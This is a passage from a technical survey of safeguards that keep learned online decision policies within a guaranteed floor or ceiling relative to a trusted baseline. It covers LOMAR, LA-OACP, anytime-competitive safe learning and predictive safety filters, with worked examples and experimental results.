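The inequality therefore holds after the last item. D is never negative, so R ≥ ρ · R_b − s, which is the floor. Li and colleagues state their theorem for the end of the episode, but the same argument works after every item, which makes the floor an anytime guarantee.

The example at ρ = 0.4 goes through the second case. After the first item, the agent has 4, the baseline has 0 and D is 10. When the item worth 10 arrives, the agent can't take it. The baseline's total rises to 10 and D falls to 0, so the right side stays at 4.

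The argument holds for proposals from any source. LOMAR's network computes a threshold for each recipient, subtracts it from the item's value and proposes the recipient with the highest score, or proposes to skip if every score is negative. The network bases its proposals on the slots that are actually free, so they account for any earlier overrides.

### When a better item can replace a worse one

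Under free disposal, a recipient may take any number of items but only the best ones count, so a filled slot no longer blocks later items. In the example, the agent could take the 4, then the 10, and end with 10. The naive rule can still fail when there is more than one recipient.

Take two recipients, A and B, for each of whom only the best item counts, and let ρ be 0.8. The first item is worth 10 to A and 8 to B. The learned policy gives it to A and the baseline gives it to B, so the agent leads 10 to 8. The second item is worth 10 to A and nothing to B. The baseline gives it to A and reaches 18, which puts the floor at 0.8 × 18 = 14.4. The agent has already given A an item worth 10, so the second item adds nothing whoever receives it, and the agent's total stays at 10, below the floor.

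LOMAR's reservation for this setting is the lead that later items could wipe out. If only one item counts for each recipient, the condition simplifies to

agent's total ≥ ρ · (sum over recipients of the larger of the two best values) − s,

where the two best values are the agent's and the baseline's at that recipient. After the learned policy's proposed match, the larger values would be 10 at A and 8 at B, so the condition requires 10 ≥ 14.4 and the rule blocks the match. The agent then follows the baseline on both items and earns 18.

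When several items count, a new item displaces the least valuable one first. The reservation for a recipient is therefore the maximum, over all i, of the agent's lead over the baseline on the i least valuable counted items. This version doesn't require a maximum value W, because it depends only on items that have already arrived. It also doesn't require skipping, because the agent can always make the baseline's choice.

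### Resources that can be divided and replenished

An agent that runs on stored solar power can use any amount of energy, and new energy arrives during the episode. LA-OACP, Yang and colleagues' method for replenishable budgets, extends the reservation to this case. At the start of each round, the agent observes how much new supply is arriving and the utility function f, which gives the reward for spending an amount x. Any supply beyond the storage capacity is lost. The program simulates the baseline with a separate hypothetical store that has the same capacity and receives the same supply.

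A surplus slot in matching corresponds here to a shortfall in remaining budget. Yang and colleagues assume that utility is L-Lipschitz, which means that spending one unit more or less changes it by at most L. If the baseline has g more units left than the agent, those units can earn it at most L · g, so the reservation is

Δ = ρ · L · max(0, baseline's remaining budget − agent's remaining budget).

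With several kinds of resource, the shortfalls in each are added up, and a larger remaining budget of one kind does not offset a shortfall in another. An amount x is permitted if the agent can afford it and if, after spending it,

agent's total ≥ ρ · baseline's total + Δ − s.

LA-OACP then projects: it picks the permitted amount closest to the one that the learned policy proposed.

Suppose that the agent and the baseline each start with 10 units, ρ is 0.8, s is 0 and L is 1. In the first round, each unit earns 0.5. The baseline spends 4 and earns 2, and the learned policy proposes to spend 8. If the agent spends x units, it earns 0.5x, and its remaining budget is x − 4 units below the baseline's whenever x exceeds 4. The condition is

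0.5x ≥ 0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × max(0, x − 4),

which holds for every x between 3.2 and about 5.33. The agent spends 5.33.

Now suppose that no new supply arrives and that each unit earns 1 in the second and last round. The baseline spends its remaining 6 units and earns a total of 8 over both rounds, so the floor is 6.4. The agent spends its remaining 4.67 units and earns a total of about 7.33. If it had spent 8 units in the first round, as the naive rule would have allowed, it would have earned a total of only 6, which is below the floor.

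The method works only if the permitted set is never empty. Yang and colleagues prove that the set always contains the baseline's amount, or everything the agent has left if that is less.

If the agent has enough budget, it spends what the baseline spends and earns the same utility, while the floor rises by only ρ times that utility. The agent's budget shortfall relative to the baseline does not grow, because both stores receive the same supply and the fuller store loses more if the capacity limit wastes any of it.

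If the agent doesn't have enough to match the baseline's spending, it spends everything it has, which is d units less than the baseline spends. By the Lipschitz assumption, it earns at most L · d less. But its budget shortfall narrows by at least d units, because it started the round with fewer units and the baseline spent d more. The reservation therefore drops by at least ρ · L · d, which covers ρ times the utility the agent missed. The condition still holds, and by induction it holds in every round. Since Δ is never negative, the floor follows.

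The theorem covers any ρ between 0 and 1, any non-negative slack and any learned policy. Yang and colleagues designed two cautious baselines for the problem, but note that any online algorithm can be used instead.

A loose L restricts the policy more than necessary, just as a loose W does. In the simulation of AI models running on solar power, the first units of energy in a round earn about 1 each, units near full demand earn 0.5 each, and units beyond full demand earn nothing. An L of 1 is therefore large enough, but the reservation then counts every missing unit as a loss of 1, even when it would have earned less.

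### Switching, blending and projection

LOMAR switches between the learned choice and the baseline's because a film goes to one user or another and cannot be split between them. When the learned choice fails the test, the agent takes the baseline's choice instead. In the energy example, switching would reduce the agent's use from 8 units to the baseline's 4, whereas projection allowed 5.33.

Projection needs a measure of distance, and the closest permitted action is not always the best. With several resources, it may cut spending on the resource that matters most that day. The closest action can also be hard to compute. If utility has diminishing returns, the permitted set is convex, and standard solvers find the nearest point. Yang and colleagues do not require diminishing returns, and without them the set may consist of separate pieces. The guarantee still holds if the solver misses the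 nearest point, because the action only has to be permitted. An operator can always use the amount from the proof.

*Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Feedback Delay* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses projection to limit costs in problems where feedback arrives late and changing the action from one step to the next adds to the cost. For any λ above 0, the method keeps the agent's cost to at most (1 + λ) times that of any given baseline.

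Blending mixes the learned policy with the trusted one, and whether it secures a floor depends on what goes into the mix. Pokou (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Online Allocation under Unreliable Advice*, blends scores. Each available item gets a learned score and a conservative fallback score, and the agent picks the item with the highest value of

(1 − α) · learned score + α · fallback score.

Pokou proves that over T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 2T · ((1 − α)ε + ακ) compared with making the best choice in every round. Here ε is the average error of the learned scores and κ is that of the fallback scores. The bound is small when both errors are small. But if α is 0.5 and the learned scores are off by 1 in every round, the bound is at least T, the maximum possible total reward, so it guarantees nothing.

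This failure can actually occur and is not just an artifact of a loose bound. Suppose item A is worth 1 and item B is worth 0. The fallback scores are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, and the learned scores are 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the blended scores are 0.4 and 0.65, so the agent picks B and earns nothing, while the fallback alone would have earned 1. If this happens in every round, the agent keeps none of the baseline's reward. A higher α limits the problem. At α = 0.8, bad learned scores can overturn the fallback's choice only when the fallback scores that choice 0.25 or less above the alternative.

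In Pokou's experiments with film ratings, the blended rule reached 0.721 of the optimum when the advice was deliberately biased, compared with 0.714 for the advice alone. A rule that recommended popular films reached only 0.677, so even the biased advice was better than a simple alternative. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about advice that is worse than the fallback.

Blending actions can do better. Suppose that utility is non-negative and has diminishing returns, and that in each round the agent spends γ times the learned policy's amount plus (1 − γ) times the baseline's, with both policies simulated on their own hypothetical budgets. Yang and colleagues prove, as a step towards a bound on average utility, that this mixture never exceeds the agent's budget. Because of diminishing returns, the agent gets at least (1 − γ) times the baseline's utility in every round. A fixed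 blend with γ = 0.2 therefore meets a floor of ρ = 0.8 without any reservation or a known L.

The drawback of blending is that the learned policy's weight stays at 0.2 in every round, even after the agent has built up a large lead. In the energy example, the blend would use 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 units, less than the 5.33 that projection permits, and the difference can grow as the lead does. This kind of blending also doesn't work for indivisible choices. An agent could follow the learned policy for a whole episode with probability 0.2 and the baseline otherwise, but that would guarantee the floor only in expectation, not in every episode.

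A fourth design projects the scores that determine the action. *Online Budgeted Matching with General Bids* (Yang, Wierman and colleagues, 2024) studies advertisers who each have a budget and bid on arriving queries. A query can go only to an advertiser who can still pay the full bid. In the paper's method, LOBM, a learned model proposes a discount on each advertiser's bid. LOBM then moves each discount into a permitted range and gives the query to the advertiser with the highest discounted bid.

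LOBM uses a running upper bound on what an optimiser with full hindsight could earn, rather than a simulated baseline. The bound comes from the dual of the matching problem, and the permitted range keeps the agent's earnings above a set fraction of it. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the width of the range, and a lower λ gives the model more freedom but weakens the guarantee. If no bid exceeds a fifth of the advertiser's budget and the remaining parameter θ is set to 1, the theorem guarantees 0.49 of the optimum at λ = 1 and 0.28 at λ = 0.5.

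No baseline can beat the optimum, so these figures are also floors against every baseline. But they may be far too low for an operator who wants to keep 95 percent of what an existing system earns. Yang and colleagues prove that with bids of up to a fifth of a budget, no deterministic method can guarantee more than 0.8 of the optimum, whereas a floor against a simulated baseline can go up to ρ = 1. On their film-advertising data, the learned model alone fell to 0.790 of the optimum in its worst test case. LOBM at λ = 0.8 fell only to 0.854, and its average was slightly higher.

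### What the proofs assume

The guarantees of LOMAR and LA-OACP depend on several facts about the problem.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards are never negative | Copying the baseline must raise the agent's total by at least as much as the floor | Copying a loss lowers the agent's total by more than it lowers the floor |
| No item is worth more than W (LOMAR without free disposal) | The reservation must cover any item that the agent has no slot for | If W is 10 and an item worth 15 arrives, the agent at ρ = 0.4 has 4 and the floor is 6 |
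| Utility changes by at most L per unit (LA-OACP) | The reservation must cover any budget that the agent lacks | A job pays 10 for 5 units and nothing for less, so an agent with 4.9 units earns 0 |
| The agent sees an item's value, or the round's utility function, before it acts | The rule checks the condition with the true reward | An overestimate lets through an action that should fail |
| The baseline can run in simulation | The rule compares the agent with the baseline's total and its remaining resources | The floor refers to the wrong baseline |

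Violating the second assumption does limited damage, so an operator who underestimates W slightly won't fall far below the floor. Each item that the agent has no slot for can push it below the floor by at most ρ times the amount by which the item's value exceeds W, which is 0.4 × 5 = 2 in the table's example.

The Lipschitz assumption can fail when a scheduler chooses among a few AI models of fixed size, because having slightly less energy can rule out a larger model and make utility drop abruptly. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their simulation by treating energy use as continuous.

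A computer can simulate the baseline when the baseline is a program and the inputs come from outside. If the baseline makes random choices, the computer draws them during the simulation, and the floor holds relative to that particular run. An operator with several trusted methods first has to combine them into one baseline, as Li and colleagues suggest.

It is harder to work out what the baseline would have earned when the agent's actions change what happens next. If a shop turns a customer away, she may not come back the following week, even though she would have under the baseline. The program can still run the baseline on the customers who did come, and the arithmetic of the proof still works, but the resulting total is not what the baseline would have earned. In a cooling plant, even the states the baseline would have acted in are unknown.

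## Can the floor hold at every step when the dynamics are unknown?

The floor can hold at every step even when the operator doesn't know the dynamics, provided they know how strongly the system reacts to a change of action and how quickly the baseline smooths out a disturbance.

Once the agent's actions have changed the temperatures in a cooling plant, nobody can observe the states and costs the baseline would have encountered. LOMAR and LA-OACP both need the baseline's running total, so neither works here. But the agent can still compute which action the baseline would take in the plant's current state. Yang and colleagues based their 2023 safeguard on the distance between that action and the agent's own.

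### A ceiling on cost at every step

They call the problem an anytime-competitive decision process. An episode has H steps. At step h the system is in state x_h, the agent takes action a_h and pays a cost c_h, and the next state is f_h(x_h, a_h). The function f_h is random, and the agent knows neither the function nor its distribution. Write J_h for the total cost of the first h steps. The agent seeks the highest expected reward subject to

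J_h(agent) ≤ (1 + λ) · J_h(baseline) + h · b,

for every step h of every episode, where the agent and the baseline face the same random draws. The operator sets λ and b. If λ is 0.2 and b is 0.3, and the baseline would have paid 10 by the fifth step, the agent may have paid at most 12 + 1.5 = 13.5.

A ceiling on cost and a floor on utility are the same kind of requirement, as we can see by rearranging both:

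agent's cost − baseline's cost ≤ λ · baseline's cost + h · b

baseline's utility − agent's utility ≤ (1 − ρ) · baseline's utility + s.

Each limits how much worse than the baseline the agent can do on the same input, and the limit is a share of the baseline's result plus a fixed amount. So λ corresponds to 1 − ρ, and h · b to the slack. The main difference is that 1 − ρ cannot exceed 1, while λ can be any size because costs have no natural upper limit. The agent may also maximise one quantity, such as revenue, while the ceiling applies to another, such as waiting time.

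"Anytime" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it means that the policy meets a limit on expected cost at every iteration of training, with a chosen confidence. This guarantee does not apply to the individual steps of an episode.

### From unseen states to a permitted set

The safeguard needs four facts about the system.

1. Each cost is at least ε, which may be zero, and changes by at most L_c when the state or the action changes by one unit.
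2. The next state changes by at most L_f when the present state or the action changes by one unit.
3. The baseline's action changes by at most L_b when the state changes by one unit.
4. If the baseline takes over the same system from two different states, the gap between the two runs after k steps is at most p(k) times the gap at the start.

Yang and colleagues call the last one the telescoping property. A thermostat usually has it, with p(k) falling towards zero, because a room that starts two degrees too warm ends up at the same temperature as one that starts at the set temperature. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related property, incremental stability, which control engineers use to compare a planned run with a disturbed one.

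Let the deviation d_j be the distance between the agent's action at step j and the action the baseline would take in the same state. The agent can compute d_j at every step.

Suppose that the agent deviates once, by d_j, and then follows the baseline. The next state differs by at most L_f · d_j from what it would have been, and k steps after that the gap is at most p(k) · L_f · d_j. To handle several deviations, picture a row of imaginary episodes. The baseline controls all of the first one. In each later one, the agent acts for one step more before the baseline takes over, and the last one is the real episode. Neighbouring episodes differ by a single deviation, so the gap between the baseline's state and the agent's is at most the sum of the gaps between neighbours:

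gap in state at step h ≤ L_f · Σ p(h − 1 − j) · d_j, summed over all earlier steps j.

A gap in state raises cost directly, and it also changes what the baseline would do. The agent's cost at step h therefore exceeds the baseline's by at most

L_c · d_h + L_c · (1 + L_b) · (gap in state at step h).

Now collect everything that a deviation at step j can add to the cost, from step j to the end of the episode. For each unit of deviation, it is at most

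Γ_j = L_c · [1 + (1 + L_b) · L_f · (p(0) + p(1) + … + p(H − 1 − j))].

For the last step the sum of the p terms is empty and Γ_H is just L_c.

The ceiling allows the agent's total cost to exceed the baseline's by λ times the baseline's cost plus h · b. Nobody observes the baseline's cost, but it is at least ε per step, so the permitted excess is at least h · (λε + b). The ceiling therefore holds at every step if, for every h,

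Γ_1 · d_1 + … + Γ_h · d_h ≤ h · (λε + b).

Everything in this condition is either known in advance or visible to the agent. In practice, the safeguard keeps a balance D, which Yang and colleagues call the allowed deviation. It starts at λε + b. At each step the agent must satisfy Γ_h · d_h ≤ D_h, and afterwards

D_{h+1} = D_h − Γ_h · d_h + λε + b.

The permitted set is thus a ball around the baseline's action with radius D_h / Γ_h. If the learned policy proposes an action outside the ball, the safeguard projects that action onto the ball. The ball is never empty, because it always contains the baseline's action. Like the reservation in matching, the weight Γ holds back, at the moment of a deviation, an amount that covers all the harm the deviation could still cause.

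Because the dynamics are unknown, the safeguard cannot separate harmful deviations from harmless ones. The ball extends equally far in all directions, so cooling more than the baseline is limited as strictly as cooling less, even though more cooling might well lower the cost.

### Three steps with numbers

Take a horizon of three steps, with L_c and L_b equal to 1, L_f equal to 0.5, p(k) = 0.5^k and λε + b = 0.5. The factor (1 + L_b) · L_f is then 1, and the weights are

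Γ_1 = 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, Γ_2 = 1 + 1 = 2, Γ_3 = 1.

If the agent uses its whole balance at every step, the balance returns to 0.5 each time.

| Step | Γ | Permitted deviation | Most it can overpay at this step | Running total | Permitted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The permitted deviation grows because a late action has less time to do harm. The agent stays well under the limit at first and reaches it exactly at the end in the worst case the constants allow. An agent that copies the baseline at step 1 keeps its balance, so it has 1.0 at step 2 and may deviate by 0.5 there. If it copies the baseline again at step 2, it may deviate by 1.5 at step 3.

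Observed costs can enlarge the balance further. The condition above assumes that the baseline incurs only the minimum cost ε. If the agent has just incurred a high cost while acting almost like the baseline, then conditions were bad and the baseline would have incurred nearly as much, which raises the ceiling.

Let λ be 0.2, ε be 1 and b be 0.3, so that λε + b is still 0.5. The agent deviates by 0.2 at step 1 and incurs a cost of 5. The baseline's cost would have been at least 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, so its first step contributes at least 1.2 × 4.8 = 5.76 to the ceiling. The safeguard subtracts the agent's cost of 5 and a further 0.3 for what the first deviation may still add at steps 2 and 3, which leaves 0.46. Adding the 0.5 for the new step gives a balance of 0.96 instead of 0.5, so the permitted deviation at step 2 is 0.48 instead of 0.25.

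The safeguard computes both balances and takes the larger. In this example the observed cost helps whenever it is above 2.7. (The published formula for the second balance leaves out the fixed allowance b for steps already taken. Including it would give 1.26 here, so the formula is stricter than it has to be, but the guarantee is unaffected.)

The same derivation works for a floor on utility, with 1 − ρ in place of λ. Only the update changes, because the safeguard now requires an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned.

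### Scheduling computing jobs around renewable power

Yang and colleagues tested the safeguard on a simulated data centre that can postpone some of its work, such as training models. Every hour the agent decides how much energy to spend. It earns revenue for completed work and incurs penalties for using energy beyond the renewable supply and for changing its energy use abruptly. The state is the backlog x, and the cost subject to the ceiling is x² + x + 1, which represents poor service. The agent does not know exactly how much work a unit of energy will complete or how much of the backlog will drop out by itself. The baseline is designed only for service and schedules as much computing as it can.

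The inputs were hourly records of Californian renewable generation and of demand on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2019. The researchers trained on the first three months of data, extended to 4,000 episodes, and tested on the last two months.

| Policy | Broke the ceiling, λ = 2 | Broke the ceiling, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 58.6% |
| Learned policy with the safeguard | 0 | 0 |
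| Untrained random network with the safeguard | 0 | 0 |

The constrained learner kept its average cost within the limit, as it was trained to do, but it often broke the step-by-step ceiling. Its violation rate rose when the ceiling was looser, probably because a higher λ also loosened the average limit in its training. A learner with no constraint had an average total cost of 2,070 and a worst of 5,016, compared with 27.9 and 35.0 for the baseline.

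The random network is the most informative row. It earned very little reward, but it never broke the ceiling, as one would expect of a proof that makes no assumption about the learned policy. (Yang and colleagues also train a policy that takes the safeguard into account, which earns more under the same ceiling.)

These ceilings are loose, however. At λ = 2 the agent's cost is allowed to reach three times the baseline's, plus 2 per step. An operator who wants to stay within 20 percent of the baseline would have to constrain the learned policy much more tightly, and the violation rates don't measure what the policy would still earn under that constraint.

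The slope of the quadratic cost is 2x + 1, which is 5 at a backlog of 2 and 41 at a backlog of 20. No single L_c covers every backlog, so the theorem applies only if something keeps the backlog below a known maximum and L_c is large enough for that maximum. Zero violations in two months of data are consistent with both conditions but do not establish them.

In a second experiment, an edge data centre ran AI models on stored renewable energy, and the ceiling applied to a penalty for fossil power. That penalty is zero whenever the battery covers demand, so ε and λε are zero, and the agent's initial freedom comes entirely from b, which was 6. If b were also zero, the agent would have to copy the baseline until it incurred a penalty.

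### When the constants are wrong

The safeguard tolerates overestimates of L_c but not underestimates. Suppose the operator in the three-step example sets L_c to 2 when it is really 1. The weights double to 5, 4 and 2, and the permitted deviations halve to 0.1, 0.125 and 0.25. The agent's excess cost over the episode is then at most 0.75, half the ceiling. The guarantee still holds, but the operator gives up some reward unnecessarily.

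Suppose L_c is really 2 but the operator estimates it as 1. The agent deviates by 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5 as before, but its cost can exceed the baseline's by up to 3.0. If the baseline incurs only the minimum cost, the ceiling allows an excess of 1.5. The calculation doesn't reveal the problem at any step, because it never measures the baseline's cost. Underestimating L_f, L_b or p causes the same kind of problem, as does overestimating the minimum cost ε.

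As with LA-OACP, no constant is valid when there are abrupt jumps, such as a server shutting itself down at 90 degrees. The operator would then have to put the ceiling on something smoother than the cost of a shutdown, such as the temperature.

Long episodes are a separate difficulty because an early deviation has more time to do harm. The size of this effect depends on p. The Lipschitz constants alone imply one p, since each step under the baseline multiplies a gap by at most L_f · (1 + L_b). In the example that product is 1, so without further knowledge the best choice is p(k) = 1, which assumes that disturbances never fade. The three cases below differ greatly over an episode of 100 steps.

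| What the operator knows | Γ at the first step | Permitted first deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances halve at each step, p(k) = 0.5^k | 3 | 0.17 |
| Only the Lipschitz constants, with L_f = 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Only the Lipschitz constants, with L_f = 0.55 | about 138,000 | less than 0.000004 |

If the baseline damps disturbances, the permitted deviation hardly changes however long the episode is, but otherwise a small increase in L_f leaves the learned policy almost no freedom. The telescoping property therefore matters a great deal, and it also restricts which baselines are useful. A cautious old controller with a good record may still be unsuitable if it lets small disturbances build up.

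Yang and colleagues accept that the agent needs all of these numbers in advance. They argue that nobody could guarantee such a strict ceiling without some knowledge of the system, and that engineers can often estimate the constants from what they know about it. This is plausible for a cooling plant with known pumps and pipes, but less plausible for a system whose physics nobody has modeled.

### Fallback policies with learned models

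The safeguard never uses a learned model to enforce the ceiling, so its permitted set doesn't grow as data accumulate. Much of the work since then has used data for safety too. A common design is what Schoellig and colleagues call a predictive safety filter. Before passing on a proposed action, the filter looks for a backup trajectory that respects every constraint and ends in a small region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If such a trajectory exists, the filter leaves the action unchanged; otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the action that makes one possible. A variant that needs less computation simulates a fixed backup policy instead of searching.

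Both variants rely on a model's predictions, so their guarantees depend on how accurate the model is. If the operator can put a firm bound on the model's errors, the guarantee can hold with certainty. If the bound comes from noisy data, the true system may lie outside it with some probability δ, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a probabilistic safety guarantee. It models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction together with its uncertainty. The method takes as given a linear backup controller and a region in which this controller can keep the system forever, whatever the disturbances. The agent may take the learned action if, with high enough probability, the backup controller could then return the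 system to that region within N steps while passing only through safe states. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The probabilities of failure at the individual steps add up, so for an overall risk of 1 percent over 1,000 steps, each step may carry a risk of only 0.001 percent. The dynamics also cannot be entirely unknown, because certifying the region requires some knowledge of the system.

A budget takes the place of the safe region in the method of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Leaving discounting aside, their agent may take the learned action if

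cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the baseline's future cost < budget.

This has the same form as LOMAR's test, but the reservation is a learned estimate. It is the future cost that the model predicts under the baseline, plus a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 4, the model predicts another 5, and the penalty is 2. The total is 11, which exceeds the budget, so the baseline takes over. After more episodes, the penalty might fall to 0.5. The total would then be 9.5, and the same action would be allowed.

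Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, every policy used during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget, though a single episode can still exceed it. The theorem requires known Lipschitz constants and a baseline that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. In five separate runs on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres, the agent roughly doubled the baseline's reward and kept to the cost limit throughout training. The software estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. This is practical, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the true dynamics lie within the stated bounds, as the theorem requires.

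*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) gives individual states stronger protection. Its agent keeps a set of all models that fit the data. It acts only on plans that, under every model in the set, obey the constraints and include a way back to a known safe region, though it does not have to return. As data arrive, the set shrinks and more plans qualify. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system meets its constraints at every step of a single run without resets. If the set does not contain the true model, violations may not be limited to a small fraction of steps, because every later plan uses the same wrong set.

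Data can give guarantees that hold with certainty. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) observe where a system goes from a grid of sampled states. They divide the space into triangles with the samples as corners, and check a safety condition at each corner with an extra margin. The margin is proportional to the Lipschitz constant and the size of the triangle, which ensures that the condition holds throughout the triangle. This gives a region that the system can stay in forever, with no failure probability δ. But the method assumes that the system has no noise, and they demonstrate it on systems with two state variables.

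Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, use a similar margin to tune a controller between experiments. The method starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if it is close enough to a safe one. Suppose a tested setting keeps a robot arm at least 5 cm from an obstacle, the limit is 2 cm, and the distance changes by at most 1.5 cm per unit change in the setting. Then all settings within 2 units qualify. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee again holds with probability 1 − δ.

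| Work | What stays within its limit | Strength | Required in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Cost relative to the baseline, at every step | Certain | Lipschitz constants, p, minimum cost |
| Strong and colleagues | State, at every step | Certain | Lipschitz constant, no noise |
| Prajapat and colleagues | State and action, at every step | Probability 1 − δ | Bound on the complexity of the dynamics, bound on noise, safe region |
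| Goodall and Belardinelli | State, at every step up to a horizon | Probability 1 − ε | Backup controller and its safe region |
| Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost of each policy used in learning | Probability 1 − δ | Lipschitz constants, complexity bound, safe baseline |
| Baumann and colleagues | Safety measures in each experiment | Probability 1 − δ | Lipschitz constant, safe settings |

Only the first of these limits is relative to the baseline. The others are absolute.

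Other recent proofs depend on further conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) assumes that its neural network has negligible bias wherever its uncertainty is low. The guarantee in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) holds with high probability for as long as the filter can find an action that meets its safety condition by a margin. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) limits its guarantee to states near those in training. It controls a flexible aircraft wing in simulation with a lightweight filter that interpolates between actions already certified as safe.

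### Estimating the constants from data

Most of these guarantees depend on a number that someone has to supply. Strong and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a known Lipschitz constant because many methods estimate it from data. But without noise, the steepest slope between any two observations can't exceed the true constant and is usually smaller. Estimates from data therefore tend to be too low, and an underestimate voids the guarantee. Estimating the constant is also circular, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out, because it requires trying actions, and under a hard safety constraint those actions already have to be safe.

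The complexity bound has the same weakness. It limits the norm of the dynamics in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which measures how irregular a function is. According to *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), finite data generally yield only an underestimate of this norm, and the rules of thumb used instead invalidate the safety guarantees. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) partly remedies this with a deliberate overestimate that has its own statistical guarantee. An operator who estimated the constants for Yang and colleagues' ceiling in a similar way could still enforce the ceiling at every step, but it would hold only with the probability that the estimates are high enough.

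## How should a policy be trained when a safeguard will change its actions?

An operator should normally train the policy with the safeguard running, because a policy that does well alone may do badly once a safeguard overrides some of its actions. Suppose the baseline earns 10 and the floor is 8. Plan A earns 13 if the agent completes it, but the safeguard would stop it halfway, and then it earns 9. Plan B earns 12 and never triggers the safeguard. Training without the safeguard leads to plan A, which earns less than the baseline once the safeguard is running. Overrides also put the agent in situations that this training never included, such as a half-finished plan A.

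Running the safeguard from the start of training creates a different problem. A new network chooses almost at random, so LOMAR blocks most of its choices and follows the baseline instead. The agent then earns about as much as the baseline whatever the network proposes, so the rewards are good but carry almost no information about the network's choices. The network doesn't improve, and LOMAR keeps blocking it. Li and colleagues call this a gridlock. Training the policy alone first and adding the switch later would partly solve it, but they object that this takes a second training run and may leave the policy stuck near a solution that suits only the unprotected problem.

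### Softening the switch

LOMAR instead makes the switch random during training. Write m for the margin by which a proposed match passes LOMAR's test:

m = R + w − ρ · (R_b + W · surplus) + s.

In use, LOMAR allows the match exactly when m is at least zero. In training, it follows the learned policy with probability

p = e^(m/t) / (1 + e^(m/t)),

where t is a temperature that the designer sets. In the earlier example with one slot, taking the item worth 4 at ρ = 0.6 gave a margin of 4 − 6 = −2. The real switch blocks that choice every time. The soft switch allows it with probability 0.45 at t = 10, 0.12 at t = 1 and practically zero at t = 0.1.

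The probability that the agent makes a particular match is then

p · (learned policy's probability) + (1 − p) · (baseline's probability).

(The printed equation gives the weight p to the baseline, but the text defines p as the probability of following the learned policy.) The network's weights affect only the first term, so if p is zero, changing them has no effect, which is the gridlock. At a high temperature, p stays near one half even for bad proposals, so the network's choices affect the reward often enough for it to learn from them. Training samples whole episodes and makes the choices in high-reward episodes more likely. As the policy improves, the designer lowers the temperature t, and the soft switch approaches the one used in deployment.

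The soft switch can allow a match that breaks the floor. This does no harm, because Li and colleagues train on generated instances before deployment and apply the strict test afterwards.

### What matched training gained

Li and colleagues measured the benefit on their film recommendations. They used 20,000 training instances and 1,000 test instances, each with 10 films and 60 users. They trained one network without the switch and three with it, at different values of ρ, and tested all four under each floor with no slack. Each cell below gives the average reward and then the empirical competitive ratio, which is the lowest share of the hindsight optimum that the network achieved on any test instance.

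| Training | Floor in use: ρ = 0.4 | Floor in use: ρ = 0.6 | Floor in use: ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the switch | 12.315, 0.800 | 11.919, 0.787 | 11.524, 0.773 |
| With the switch at ρ = 0.4 | 12.364, 0.819 | 11.982, 0.807 | 11.538, 0.766 |
| With the switch at ρ = 0.6 | 12.288, 0.804 | 11.990, 0.807 | 11.543, 0.762 |
| With the switch at ρ = 0.8 | 12.284, 0.804 | 11.989, 0.800 | 11.561, 0.765 |

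As a reminder, the unprotected policy had 12.909 and 0.544, the greedy baseline 11.000 and 0.723, and the optimum averaged 13.209.

Most of the protection comes from the switch itself. At ρ = 0.4, adding the switch only at deployment raises the ratio from 0.544 to 0.800, and matched training adds another 0.019. Matched training also raises the average reward by 0.4 percent at ρ = 0.4, 0.6 percent at ρ = 0.6 and 0.3 percent at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, however, it lowers the ratio from 0.773 to 0.765, which Li and colleagues attribute to a few hard instances. This drop doesn't break the floor, because the floor compares the agent with the greedy baseline, not with the optimum.

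Matched training has the highest average in every column of the published table, but the gains are under one percent and the table doesn't report the spread across training runs, so some of the advantage may be chance. Training for the wrong floor can also be worse than training without the switch. With ρ = 0.4 in use, the networks trained at 0.6 and 0.8 both earned slightly less than the network trained without the switch. Still, training with the switch took about as long as training without it, so there is little reason to leave it out.

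The gain was much larger on one test with unfamiliar inputs, from a second experiment in which the agent assigned crowdsourced tasks to workers. Li and colleagues trained on instances with 10 workers and 60 tasks, then tested on instances with 100 of each. The unprotected policy averaged 32.938, compared with 40.830 for the greedy baseline. At ρ = 0.4, adding the switch only after training gave 33.580, while training with it gave 37.030, about 10 percent more. But no combination of training and floor did as well as the greedy baseline alone.

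### Differentiating through the projection

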